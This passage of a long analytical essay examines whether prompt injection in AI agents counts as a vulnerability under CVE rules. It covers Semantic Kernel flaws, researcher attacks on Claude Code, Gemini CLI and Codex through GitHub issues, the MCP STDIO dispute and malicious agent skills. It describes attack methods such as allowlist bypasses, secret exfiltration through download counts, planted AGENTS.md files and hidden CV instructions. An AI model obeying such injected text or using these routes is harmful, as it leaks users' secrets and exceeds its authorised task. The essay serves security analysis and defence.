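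The attacker uses almost the same message each time, but fixing the image problem would leave the other two. Thacker complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. He advises researchers to name the harmful action in the title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". He has a financial interest in this, because companies do not usually pay for duplicates, but the three problems would need separate repairs either way. OpenClaw's refusal to accept reports that show only an injection follows the same reasoning.

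Thacker makes an exception for systems whose product is the model's judgement, and would call prompt injection a vulnerability there. Suppose a company uses a model to read its security logs and flag attacks. An intruder who can write text into the logs may get the model to ignore the intrusion, without the model misusing any tool. The only sure remedy is for a person to check every log, which defeats the purpose of the system.

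David C's article gives another example of this exception, in which a recruiter uses a model to score job applications and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. No data leaves the company and no command runs, but the recruiter gets a corrupted result. Thacker's figure of 5% for such cases is an impression from his own work and will become less reliable as organisations let models make more decisions like this.

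### The argument that obeying a stranger is itself the flaw

Someone could object that Thacker overlooks what the user was promised. People who ask an agent to summarise their email expect it to take orders from them and not from everyone who writes to them. They expect this without being told, which makes it a good candidate for an implicit security policy. The agent breaks that policy when it acts on the attacker's message, whichever tool it uses. On this view, Thacker's remedies block three routes an attacker could use but leave the cause in place, and a developer who adds a fourth tool may open another route.

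The objection is strongest when users have loosened the controls themselves. Suppose a user turns off approval for outgoing messages so that the agent can answer routine questions overnight. The email tool then works as documented, and Thacker's remedy would restore the approval prompt the user removed. But the user allowed the agent to send messages on the user's behalf, not on behalf of anyone who writes in. If the agent forwards private correspondence to an attacker, it exceeds that permission even though no control failed.

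However, obedience to third-party instructions is too broad to be a general test for vulnerabilities. It would include a web page that makes an agent answer in rhyme and an installation guide that the user wants the agent to follow. The implicit policy can therefore only forbid the agent from doing things for a stranger that the user has not authorised, and anyone applying it has to look at what the agent does, as Thacker recommends.

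Both arguments are relevant to the CVE definition, which requires a weakness in the product and a violated policy. Whether a policy was violated depends on what the user authorised, while Thacker's question of what the application allowed helps to find the weakness. A vulnerability report needs to cover both, because showing only that a model obeyed a web page gives the supplier nothing specific to repair, and showing only that an agent can send email describes a feature.

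### Semantic Kernel: a tool the model should not have had

In 2026, Microsoft published CVE IDs for two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The flaws show that a weakness can lie entirely outside the model. Microsoft (2026) explains both flaws and how it fixed them.

CVE-2026-25592 affected agents built with Semantic Kernel, which could run Python code in a sandboxed container on Microsoft's cloud service instead of on the computer running the agent. A helper function copied files from the container to that computer. Microsoft meant only developers to call the function, but someone had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. The model could therefore choose which file to copy and where to put it, and the function did not check the destination.

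An attacker who had injected instructions could have the agent create a harmful program in the container, where it could do little damage, and then copy it into the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user signs in. Microsoft removed the mark that let the model call the copying function. It also added a check on the destination for developers who call the function from their own code.

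The other flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search feature. When a user asked Microsoft's demonstration agent for hotels in Paris, the model passed "Paris" to the search tool, which inserted it into a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the results. An attacker who controlled the text passed as the city name could add their own commands. The developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but Microsoft's researchers found a way around the list. The repaired version allows only a short list of safe operations.

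Microsoft says that the model behaved as designed in both cases, and concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary". The repairs support this, because they did not require making the model better at recognising an attack. After the fix, an injected instruction might still get the model to search for a strange city name, but the search would return no hotels.

The search flaw also shows that a warning in the manual may do little to help a supplier. According to intelligibberish's *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK Could Let Attackers Hijack Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft had already warned developers in its documentation not to let a model's output set the filters. Semantic Kernel's own search tool allowed this by default, so developers who accepted the default would have gone against the advice without writing any code. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE ID despite the warning.

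These decisions were easy for Microsoft because it had found the flaws itself, had never intended to give the model a file-copying tool, and could fix them all without removing a feature customers relied on. Suppliers have more room to disagree with researchers when an agent needs the dangerous tool to do its job.

### Three coding agents at Black Hat 2026

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented such cases at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He had attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own public projects on GitHub. Anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, there, and the companies had set their agents to read new issues and sort or answer them.

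These agents ran in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software. A pipeline often holds secrets, such as access keys that allow changes to the project's code, and nobody is there to approve the agent's actions. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, notes that Meged used the default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's settings.

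Meged looked for mistakes in the program around the model and did not regard the injection itself as the flaw. According to Arent's detailed published notes on the talk, Meged believes that untrusted text will always reach the model and that this is a property of the interface rather than a bug.

#### Claude Code: three repairs in three months

Anthropic offers a version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub pipelines. In one mode, the project's owner writes the prompt and chooses the tools. In the mode that Meged attacked, someone mentions Claude in an issue and Anthropic's defaults determine what the agent may do.

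Those defaults allowed a few git commands if they passed 23 checks for suspicious characters. One of these commands has an option that names another program to run, and the option contains no suspicious characters. A stranger's issue could therefore lead Claude to run arbitrary code and reveal the pipeline's secrets. Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's access to the shell.

Meged then found that Claude Code approved more than forty commands automatically because they only read files. A separate, shorter list confined some of them to the project's folder, but the others could read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested if he could get data out. He got data out through a feature that copied the agent's results into a report on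 the pipeline's run, and Anthropic closed that channel.

The agent could still read the files, so Meged looked for another way to send their contents out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 well-known sites without asking. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that displays a public download count for each model. Meged had the agent fetch pages in a pattern that spelled out a secret in those counts. According to Arent, Anthropic issued three patches over about three months. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316, but does not say which of the three attacks the ID covers.

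Anthropic's answer about the file restriction is hard to reconcile with how OpenClaw handled a similar mistake. OpenClaw had also left entries off a protective list, and it rated the flaw as high severity because it regarded the list as a boundary. Anthropic's list blocked a common command from reading outside the project, so a company that saw this could reasonably assume that the agent could not read there at all. That assumption could amount to an implicit policy, whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic's position was more reasonable before anyone had shown a way to get the data out, because the harm to the project was much less clear then.

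#### Gemini CLI: a rating of 10.0

Google's agent, Gemini CLI, approved every tool request automatically when it ran in a pipeline, and relied on two other protections. One removed secret keys from the process the agent worked in, but Meged found that the agent could still read them from the process that had started it. The other was a list of permitted commands, which Gemini CLI checked when it set up its tools but not when it ran a command. By opening one issue, a stranger could gain the ability to change the code of a project that many other people's installations depend on.

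Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes work on the same product at about the same time by other researchers, at Pillar Security. Pillar first reported the problem in a different Google project on 16 April 2026. Four days later, Pillar demonstrated a full attack on Gemini CLI's own project, using access keys that another tool had left in a file.

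Google published a security advisory on 24 April about a flaw in Gemini CLI and gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee's finding that an outsider could get Gemini CLI to load hostile content as its own configuration before the sandbox started. Similarly, the Claude Code settings took effect before the user had answered the trust dialog.

According to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google tightened both the list of permitted tools and the handling of folder trust when nobody is present to answer a prompt. The advisory includes a warning that the folder trust change could break existing automated jobs, but Google evidently considered the safer default worth that risk.

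#### Codex: instructions left for the next agent

OpenAI used Codex in its own project to find duplicate bug reports. Codex first read each issue and classified it. An ordinary program checked the classification, and then Codex ran again with an access key that let it label the issue.

Both runs used the same folder. Codex treats any AGENTS.md file in that folder as instructions, much as Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md. Meged's issue led the first run to write such a file, and the second run followed it while it had access to the key. The check between the runs did not prevent this, because the classification was correct. According to Arent's notes, OpenAI had given the first run no tools, but the notes do not explain how it could still write a file.

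OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files it protects. According to Underhill, OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Neither Underhill nor Arent reports a CVE ID.

#### Why similar attacks received different labels

Witts finds that in all three products, one part of the system marks something as safe and another part with more authority relies on that mark. All three attacks also began with a public issue and could expose valuable keys, so potential harm does not explain why the vendors classified them differently.

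The cases were handled differently partly because the faults were in different places. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the faulty checks were in software that the vendors supply to others. In Codex, much of the fault was in how OpenAI had set up a job for its own project. CVE IDs identify flaws in products, so OpenAI had a fair reason to repair the job without requesting one.

A researcher could answer that Codex itself loads AGENTS.md as instructions, and would do so in any customer's pipeline set up the same way. NVIDIA, whose security team tested a related attack, described Codex's trust in the file as "by design" in April 2026. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organisations with similar jobs may still be exposed. On the available evidence, loading the file was a documented feature of Codex, but OpenAI's pipeline was vulnerable because it let an untrusted run write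 the file that a trusted run would load.

How vendors assign CVE IDs also matters. The Gemini CLI flaw had the highest possible severity, yet The Hacker News reported in April that it had no CVE ID. securityv0 (2026) describes earlier attacks of the same kind on three vendors' agents, including Claude Code's security reviewer and Gemini CLI. One used the title of a proposed code change to make Claude's reviewer publish secret keys in a comment. The vendors handled these reports through bug bounties or advisories, and none of the attacks received a CVE ID.

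Researchers kept finding similar flaws during the year. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub version could expose a pipeline's secrets while reading untrusted content. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described how an issue posted to the Codex project could have given an attacker control over the package that developers download.

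### Can a model's refusal be a security boundary?

All of these attacks required the model to follow the stranger's text. If it had refused, the faulty checks would not have mattered, at least on that attempt. Vendors work hard to train models to refuse, with good results. In the tests Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, injections against the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, even without auto mode.

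A vendor could argue that a model that refuses almost every attack should count as a boundary. No boundary is perfect, since attackers guess passwords and escape sandboxes. Approval prompts are an accepted control even though users approve nearly all of them, and such a model may protect users better than a prompt they click without reading.

That is a good argument for training models to refuse, but a failed refusal can be harder to fix than a sandbox escape. An escape usually exploits a mistake in the sandbox's code, and a developer who corrects it stops that attack for everyone. When a model follows a hostile page, there may be no particular mistake to correct, and further training may defeat one wording of the attack but leave others that work.

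Low failure rates also protect less against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.09% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent. An attack that fails once may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts. The calculation only shows why a rate that seems reassuring for one email may be less reassuring for a public project where strangers can keep posting issues.

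Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a related concern from the researchers behind Friendly Fire, the attack on agents checking a hostile library. If an agent decides on its own which code is safe to run, an attacker can target that decision and only has to get the code past the model, not the user.

A model's refusal is therefore better understood as a defence that lowers risk than as a boundary that enforces a policy. On this view, a vendor can rely on the CVE rule about imperfect detection (4.1.6) when a researcher gets past the refusal once, but it cannot also cite the model's refusals as proof that strangers have no way to reach the user's files.

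### The invoice instruction on a web page

In the fourth version of the running example, the user asks Claude Code to find out how a customer wants invoices laid out. A page it fetches contains the sentence "Run the setup script, then upload the report." If Claude only reports this sentence to the user, nothing has gone wrong, even though a stranger's instruction reached the model.

Suppose instead that Claude requests permission to download and run a script from the page. If Claude Code shows the command accurately and the user approves it, the user has authorised that command. The user may wrongly believe that the command was Claude's idea, though, and Claude Code cannot reliably correct this because it cannot determine which text led to the request. It could at least display a notice that the session has included outside pages. The lack of such a notice is a reason to improve the permission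 prompt, but on its own it is weak grounds for a vulnerability report.

The case for a vulnerability is much stronger if Claude Code is in auto mode, the classifier allows the commands, and the script sends the user's billing report to the page's author. The user asked only about a layout and did not choose the page's text or its author. Someone with no right to the user's private data has caused it to leave the computer. If the attack works under the default settings, the CVE rule on directly exploitable defaults (4.1.3.3) supports assigning an ID.

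Anthropic could reply that it documents auto mode as a best effort, and a CNA may decline to treat a well-documented and widely known default as a vulnerability (4.1.3.4). That reply is weaker here than for an installed skill, because a user who knows that a classifier makes mistakes has not agreed to let any web page attempt to access their files. Anthropic would have a better answer to a purely hypothetical attack. Its own tests found no successful injections against Claude in auto mode, so the researcher would need to demonstrate one. Following Thacker's advice, the researcher's report should then say that a web page can cause Claude Code to run a script and upload private files without approval, and it should identify the control that could have prevented this.

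The instruction might also be genuine. A customer could have written it for its own suppliers, who have to run a script and upload a report each month. Claude would still exceed its task by following it, because the user only wanted to know about the layout. Nobody would have attacked the user, but the accident would suggest that a malicious page could get Claude to do the same thing.

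## When many products share one risky design

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each fix the flaws that Meged found in their coding agents, because each company had made its own mistakes. A 2026 dispute over MCP concerned a weakness that many products shared because they relied on the same part of the standard. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published on 15 April, describes how strangers could run commands on computers where these products were installed. OX blames MCP's design and wants the weakness fixed once, in MCP itself. Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour "expected" and did not change the design.

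### How a configuration entry starts a program

An MCP client contacts a server on another machine over the web. For servers on the client's own computer, MCP has a transport called STDIO (standard input and output). The client starts the server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through the program's text input and output.

Suppose an accountant wants an agent to look up invoices with a tool on their computer. They add an entry to the agent's configuration that names the tool's program and any options it needs. When the agent starts, the client reads the entry and asks the operating system to run the program. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* traces these steps in MCP's official software development kit (SDK) for Python, which is code that developers use to add MCP to their products. The SDK does not first check that the program is an MCP server. If the entry names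 another command, the client reports an error, but the security company ARMO points out that the command has already run by then.

As with git's credential helper, this is normal for a configuration the user controls, because the accountant can already run any program on that computer.

The risk is different when a stranger can write the entry. Suppose the accountant's firm also has a web application where staff build their own agents, with a form for adding an MCP server. Whoever fills in the form chooses a program that will run on the firm's server, and if the form is open to the internet, that could be anyone. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* explains that STDIO is designed for one trusted caller and cannot detect when several people begin to share a server.

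### What OX Security found

Four OX researchers began the work in November 2025 and went through more than 30 disclosure processes before publishing, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. A later version of OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 vulnerable products, three of them unnamed. Twelve of the 17 have their own CVE IDs. The advisory corrects OX's April table, which gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same ID. OX also lists five related CVE IDs from other researchers' reports.

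The products differed in who could choose the program.

| Product | Who could choose the program | CVE ID from OX's work |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach its server, which gave out access tokens without a login | None |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered an account, which was open to all | CVE-2026-33224 |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 |
| DocsGPT | Anyone who altered a request meant for adding a remote server | CVE-2026-26015 |
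| Windsurf | The author of web content that the agent processed | CVE-2026-30615 |
| Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | The author of outside text, if the user approved a change to the configuration | None |

The CVE IDs are a poor guide to how exposed each product was. LangFlow was open to more people than LiteLLM, yet only LiteLLM has an ID. LiteLLM's flaw would also matter less in a company where every user with a login is an administrator already allowed to run programs on the server.

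Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. A hostile page could lead the agent to add an entry to its own MCP configuration, and Windsurf then started the program named in that entry without any user action. The other coding agents required at least one approval. OX reports that their vendors do not count the result as a vulnerability, because the user explicitly approved the change to the file. OX objects that the user may not have known what the change would do. Vendors and researchers disagree about folder-trust dialogs for much the same reason.

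Two other products, Upsonic and Flowise, had already tried to prevent this kind of attack by allowing only programs on a list to run. Some of the listed programs can run other commands when given certain options, and OX used this to bypass the restriction in both products. Upsonic responded by warning its users.

#### Counts and estimates

OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which is direct evidence that the flaw affected more than test installations. It also found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active. VentureBeat describes the figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances as an extrapolation from those 7,000, but later in the same article refers to 200,000 servers that OX "documented".

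Neither figure measures how many computers a stranger could have taken over. A public server may use STDIO only to start a program its owner chose, and an outsider cannot exploit that setting without a way to change it. The 150 million downloads in OX's title are an even worse guide to the number of victims, since one developer or automated job can download the same package many times. OX therefore has good evidence of a repeated fault but only a rough idea of its extent. It also sells a product that detects the fault, and it announced the new detection in the same post.

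In a separate test, OX submitted a harmless sample to 11 catalogues of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. This result concerns how catalogues review submissions. When someone installs a hostile server from a catalogue, STDIO runs the program they chose, as Claude Code did with Cato's altered skill.

### What Anthropic said

Many reports attribute to Anthropic the argument that STDIO's way of starting programs is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what reaches it, but that wording comes from OX. VentureBeat established that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had stated on the record. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* quotes the same word. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* quotes two words, "expected behavior", and CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) only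 paraphrases the position. Anthropic had issued no public statement by 1 May and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

The best arguments for Anthropic's position therefore come mostly from other people, and they may not be Anthropic's own reasons. In VentureBeat's version, anyone who can write to the configuration is already authorized to run commands on that machine, so starting the program they name is a feature.

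Anthropic updated MCP's security file nine days after OX first contacted the company in January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the file now advised that MCP adapters (code that connects a product to MCP servers), and STDIO ones in particular, "should be used with caution". OX's researchers told VentureBeat that the change "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation who is otherwise critical of Anthropic, called the change a meaningful step. A developer who reads the advice may design a safer product, but the SDK still starts whatever the entry names.

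By then Anthropic no longer formally owned MCP, having donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The MCP project's security policy, in a copy from July 2026, explains the design at greater length than anything on record from Anthropic. In it, the maintainers write that the SDK does not protect the client from a malicious local server, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They add that STDIO "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation themselves.

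This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a hostile server did harm after the user started it. It answers OX less well, because OX's main examples concern how an outsider got to choose the server.

### One CVE ID or many

CVE Program rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. It requires the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to consider whether that functionality or specification can be used securely.

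- If there is a secure way, the CNA MUST assign a CVE ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If there is no option to use it securely, the CNA MUST assign a single CVE ID.
- If the CNA is uncertain, it SHOULD assign different IDs to each known vulnerable implementation.

SQL injection shows how the first clause works. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command gets its own ID, but the database doesn't get one for running the command, because the site's developers could have used a parameterised query.

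#### The reading on which each product is at fault

A developer can use STDIO securely by deciding in advance which programs it may start. Penligent, another security vendor, uses OX's own examples to distinguish the intended use, in which a fixed command starts a local server, from the unsafe use, in which the product passes along a command that somebody else supplied. OX's advice to developers also implies that secure use is possible, because OX recommends either blocking outside input completely or letting it select only from "trusted pre-configured commands".

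Some developers have also fixed their own products while the standard stayed the same. LiteLLM released a fixed version, as did MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) uses the MCP Inspector flaw as an example of familiar weaknesses returning in AI software. The CVE rules recommend treating flaws as separate when people can fix them independently (4.1.9 and 4.2.11), which also favours giving each product its own ID.

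The MCP project has written down part of what secure use requires for desktop software. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) sets rules for clients that let people add a local server with one click. The client MUST show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. The proposal dates from July 2025, before OX began its research, and now has the status "Final".

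#### The reading on which the standard is at fault

OX argues that developers inherit the danger from the SDKs, often without knowing it. The same mistake appeared in many products, including some whose developers had seen the risk and tried to block it. Even MCP Inspector, which the MCP project itself maintains, had a flaw of this kind. Rees told VentureBeat that "it stops being a developer mistake" when so many independent products fail in the same way.

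The official consent rules would not have helped most of the products on OX's list. A consent dialog protects someone at their own computer from a command somebody else wrote. In a web application, the attacker fills in the form and would also click "approve", and the owner of the server would never see the dialog.

A fixed list of programs also conflicts with the purpose of some products. If a service lets customers connect any MCP server they like, its developers cannot list the acceptable programs in advance. Filtering the commands is unreliable, as OX showed with Upsonic and Flowise. On this view, a product can use STDIO securely only if it gives up much of what makes STDIO useful.

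#### Does a secure way have to be realistic?

The two readings differ over what counts as "a secure way". If any workable method counts, each product should have its own ID. If it must also be a method that ordinary developers can be expected to find and apply, OX has a case for a single ID.

The wording of the rule favours separate IDs. It allows a single ID only if there is "no option" for secure use, and a method that many developers overlook is still an option. Even a service that accepts any server could run each customer's servers in isolated containers, or accept only remote servers, which don't require it to start a program. Several vendors rejected OX's reports because they already used containers. OX accepts that a container can keep an attacker away from other customers' data, though the attacker could still use the computing power for purposes such as mining cryptocurrency.

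A CNA that is uncertain SHOULD still assign separate IDs, so to get a single ID, OX would have to show that secure use is impossible. Its own advice to developers suggests that it is possible.

OX might instead cite rule 4.2.13, under which products that are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code MUST share one ID. The products do share the SDK's code for starting programs. But that code is vulnerable only if starting the program named in an entry is itself a flaw, which is the point already in dispute.

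The IDs assigned so far fit the first clause of rule 4.2.14. A CNA can follow that clause and still think the standard is badly designed, because the rule covers only how many IDs to assign. The repeated failures are much better evidence that STDIO is easy to misuse than that it is impossible to use safely.

### Repairing the standard once

OX asked for a change in the official SDKs, suggesting that they either start only programs declared in a manifest or include a list of permitted commands. This would avoid relying on more than 30 separate disclosures, which are slow and sometimes go unanswered. In OX's April table, three of the ten entries were marked as patched, one had a warning and six were only "reported". VentureBeat adds that a company that patches LiteLLM can expose itself again by setting up STDIO in another product.

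A safer SDK would also protect products that nobody has examined. When developers repair each product separately, they fix only the flaws that researchers have found, and new products can still be built with the same flaws.

OX goes too far in claiming that such a change would "instantly" protect everything built on the SDKs. Developers would still have to adopt the new version and release their products again, and users would have to install the update. Software that starts local servers with its own code would not benefit. The SDKs themselves can be updated quickly, though. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that four leading SDKs supported the large MCP revision of 28 July by the end of its first day.

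OX itself exposed a more serious problem with the list of permitted commands. Upsonic and Flowise had similar lists, and the lists failed because some of the permitted programs can run other commands. Many legitimate MCP servers use those same programs to start. An SDK that allowed them would give everyone who uses it the same weakness, but blocking them would stop many harmless servers from working.

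A manifest avoids that problem only if strangers cannot edit it. In a web application that lets visitors add servers, the developers would have to decide who may add entries to the manifest, and they got that same decision wrong with the configuration.

### Leaving the checks to each developer

The argument for leaving STDIO alone is that the SDK lacks the information needed to screen an entry. It receives a program's name but not whether the computer's owner or a website visitor typed it, which the product's developer knows. A rule strict enough for a public website would be a nuisance to the accountant, who only wants to start a tool on their own machine. VentureBeat also reports the concern that restricting what STDIO may start would move the danger into the programs it still allows.

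But developers can pass this responsibility along without anyone accepting it. OX's advisory lists 13 products or components whose maintainers rejected its reports, among them MCP itself, code from Amazon and NVIDIA, and the four coding agents in the table above. In the replies that flyingpenguin reproduces, the maintainers of FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building MCP servers, said that STDIO starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". LangChain, whose adapter connects agents to MCP servers, said that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. Cursor relied on the user, who has to accept the change to the configuration. Each reply is defensible on its own, but together they leave much of the work to application developers, who may have chosen a toolkit so that they would not need to understand how MCP starts a program, and to users, who may not understand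 it either.

Rees objects that "guidance is not an architectural control". The NSA, the American intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, divides the responsibility. Its May 2026 guidance describes MCP as "flexible and underspecified" and calls for careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. It also notes that, according to MCP's own documentation, the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles. That is a fair description of a written standard, but the SDKs are software, and their maintainers can change the default behavior.

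Databases are again a useful model for a compromise. They offer parameterised queries but still accept raw commands from developers who need them. MCP's SDKs could offer a standard function that starts only servers an administrator has registered, and require developers to call a plainly labelled unsafe function for anything else. The accountant's tool would still work. A developer building a web form would have to choose the unsafe function deliberately, and a reviewer could search the code for it. This would not repair products already in use, and some developers would choose the unsafe function for convenience. But it would be far less disruptive than a ban on arbitrary programs and more effective than advice to be cautious.

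The project's largest recent change, the July revision, was mainly about remote connections, logins and interfaces that servers can display inside an application. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the internet company Akamai says that the revision removes some risks from the protocol, such as prompts initiated by servers, but gives developers more to check themselves. Kale, who builds agent systems with MCP, also concludes that enforcement has moved from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. Local servers are still a topic for the maintainers, and the MCP project's security group lists the isolation of STDIO processes among the topics it shares with the group responsible for MCP's transports.

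## Malicious skills as misuse and as malware

The developers in the MCP dispute had all acted in good faith but disagreed about whose mistake had given strangers access. When somebody writes a skill to steal passwords, that person is clearly at fault. The skill is malware, meaning software or instructions written to do harm, and the third label, misuse risk, is meant for such cases.

Reports on skill security use words such as "vulnerable" and "malicious" for at least four different problems, so these labels are easy to misapply.

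### Four problems that reports confuse

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | The invoice skill's setup script copies saved passwords to its author's server. | The registry removes the skill. Users delete it and change their passwords. |
| Vulnerable skill | An honest author's script runs a command that a customer typed into the name field of an invoice. | The author fixes the script. |
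| Vulnerable agent | The user told the agent to ask before every shell command, and a bug lets the script run anyway. | The supplier fixes the agent. |
| Sound agent whose own user harms others | The user has the agent send false invoices to companies that ordered nothing. | The supplier closes the account or trains the model to refuse. |

The password-stealing skill and the false invoices are both misuse of an agent that works as intended. The skill harms the person who installed it, and that person would welcome a sandbox or a clear warning, whereas someone who sends false invoices harms other people and would switch such protections off.

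Researchers sometimes call the techniques of malicious skills vulnerabilities. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 malicious skills "with 632 vulnerabilities", using the word for techniques such as collecting passwords or downloading a script. Nobody is going to repair these techniques, because they are the purpose of the skill, and under the CVE rules malicious code is not itself a vulnerability. The rules refer to code, whereas the researchers found 84% of the techniques in the written instructions of SKILL.md files. But a CNA has no obvious reason to treat written instructions to steal passwords differently from a program that steals them.

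Two papers give different accounts of the espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes state-sponsored attackers who used Claude Code to scout networks and collect credentials, which would make the attackers the agent's own users. Liu, Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, cite the campaign as a case in which a harmless-looking skill installed a back door. Better protection against installed skills would help only if the second account is correct.

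*ClawdPwned*, an audit of OpenClaw's marketplace ClawHub, counts different problems together. Its list of likely malicious skills includes one that harvests credit card details and one that manipulates Reddit votes through many accounts while trying to avoid detection. The Reddit skill may do exactly what the person who installed it wanted, while harming other people. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) has a separate class for offensive and dual-use skills, such as tools for testing a company's defences, and acknowledges that whether they are malicious depends on context.

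A benign skill can also become malicious without its author doing anything, if an attacker takes over the repository that hosts it. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found seven abandoned code repositories that an attacker could take over. Skill marketplaces still pointed to 121 skills in them, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### How many skills have flaws

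Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills in public code repositories. After removing duplicates and very short entries, they had 31,132 skills. They searched these with pattern rules and ready-made detectors, then had a language model judge the candidates. They found that 26.1% contained at least one vulnerability, a figure that has been widely quoted. To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. About 87% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable according to these labels, and it caught about 83% of the vulnerable ones. The researchers estimated that the true share was between 23% and 30%.

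That range depends on the paper's definition of a vulnerability, which deliberately covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm. A skill that steals passwords counts the same as one that fails to specify which version of a component it needs. Skills for security testing had a rate of 67.4%, since their intended functions can look harmful. Excluding them lowers the overall share to 24.8%.

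The same paper reports that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran suspicious skills from the same two sites and confirmed only 0.16% of the total as malicious. Their method misses some attacks, but the thirtyfold difference suggests that code that looks malicious often isn't.

Snyk (2026) published a similar survey in February 2026, covering 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and a critical one in 534 (13.4%). The flaws include passwords accidentally left in the text. Snyk also counts reading outside content as a flaw, though it concedes that this is "often the skill's entire purpose".

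Snyk's headline gives the figure as "1467 Malicious Payloads", about nineteen times the 76 that the article confirms, so repeating it overstates the number of malicious skills. The headline also puts prompt injection at 36% of skills, but the article's figures show it in 2.6% of those on ClawHub.

The marketplaces' scanners disagree even more widely. Holzbauer and colleagues report that they flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The maintainers of a library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found that some alarms come from rules that flag a skill for theft whenever it reads its own access key and contacts its own service. The honest invoice skill would do both when it uploads a report to the accounting service.

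Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the projects around them. Of 2,887 pairings of a skill and a repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is a share of the flagged pairings, not of all skills. It is also limited evidence that the other flagged skills are harmless, because someone who writes a malicious skill can write a matching project to go with it.

### How many skills are malicious

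Liu, Chen and colleagues used the strictest test for malicious skills. They began with 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used pattern rules and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its files, commands and network traffic. They observed suspicious behavior in 762 of them. Two researchers then reviewed those 762 independently, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it so. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the original total.

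The security company Koi (2026) reached a far higher figure in early February, when it audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%). An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of the malicious skills used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc.

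Later that spring, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the marketplace's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. The researchers, from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, warn that the verdicts are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The verdicts come mostly from a language model, and people have not yet checked them systematically.

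| Source | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two indexes, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour seen in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
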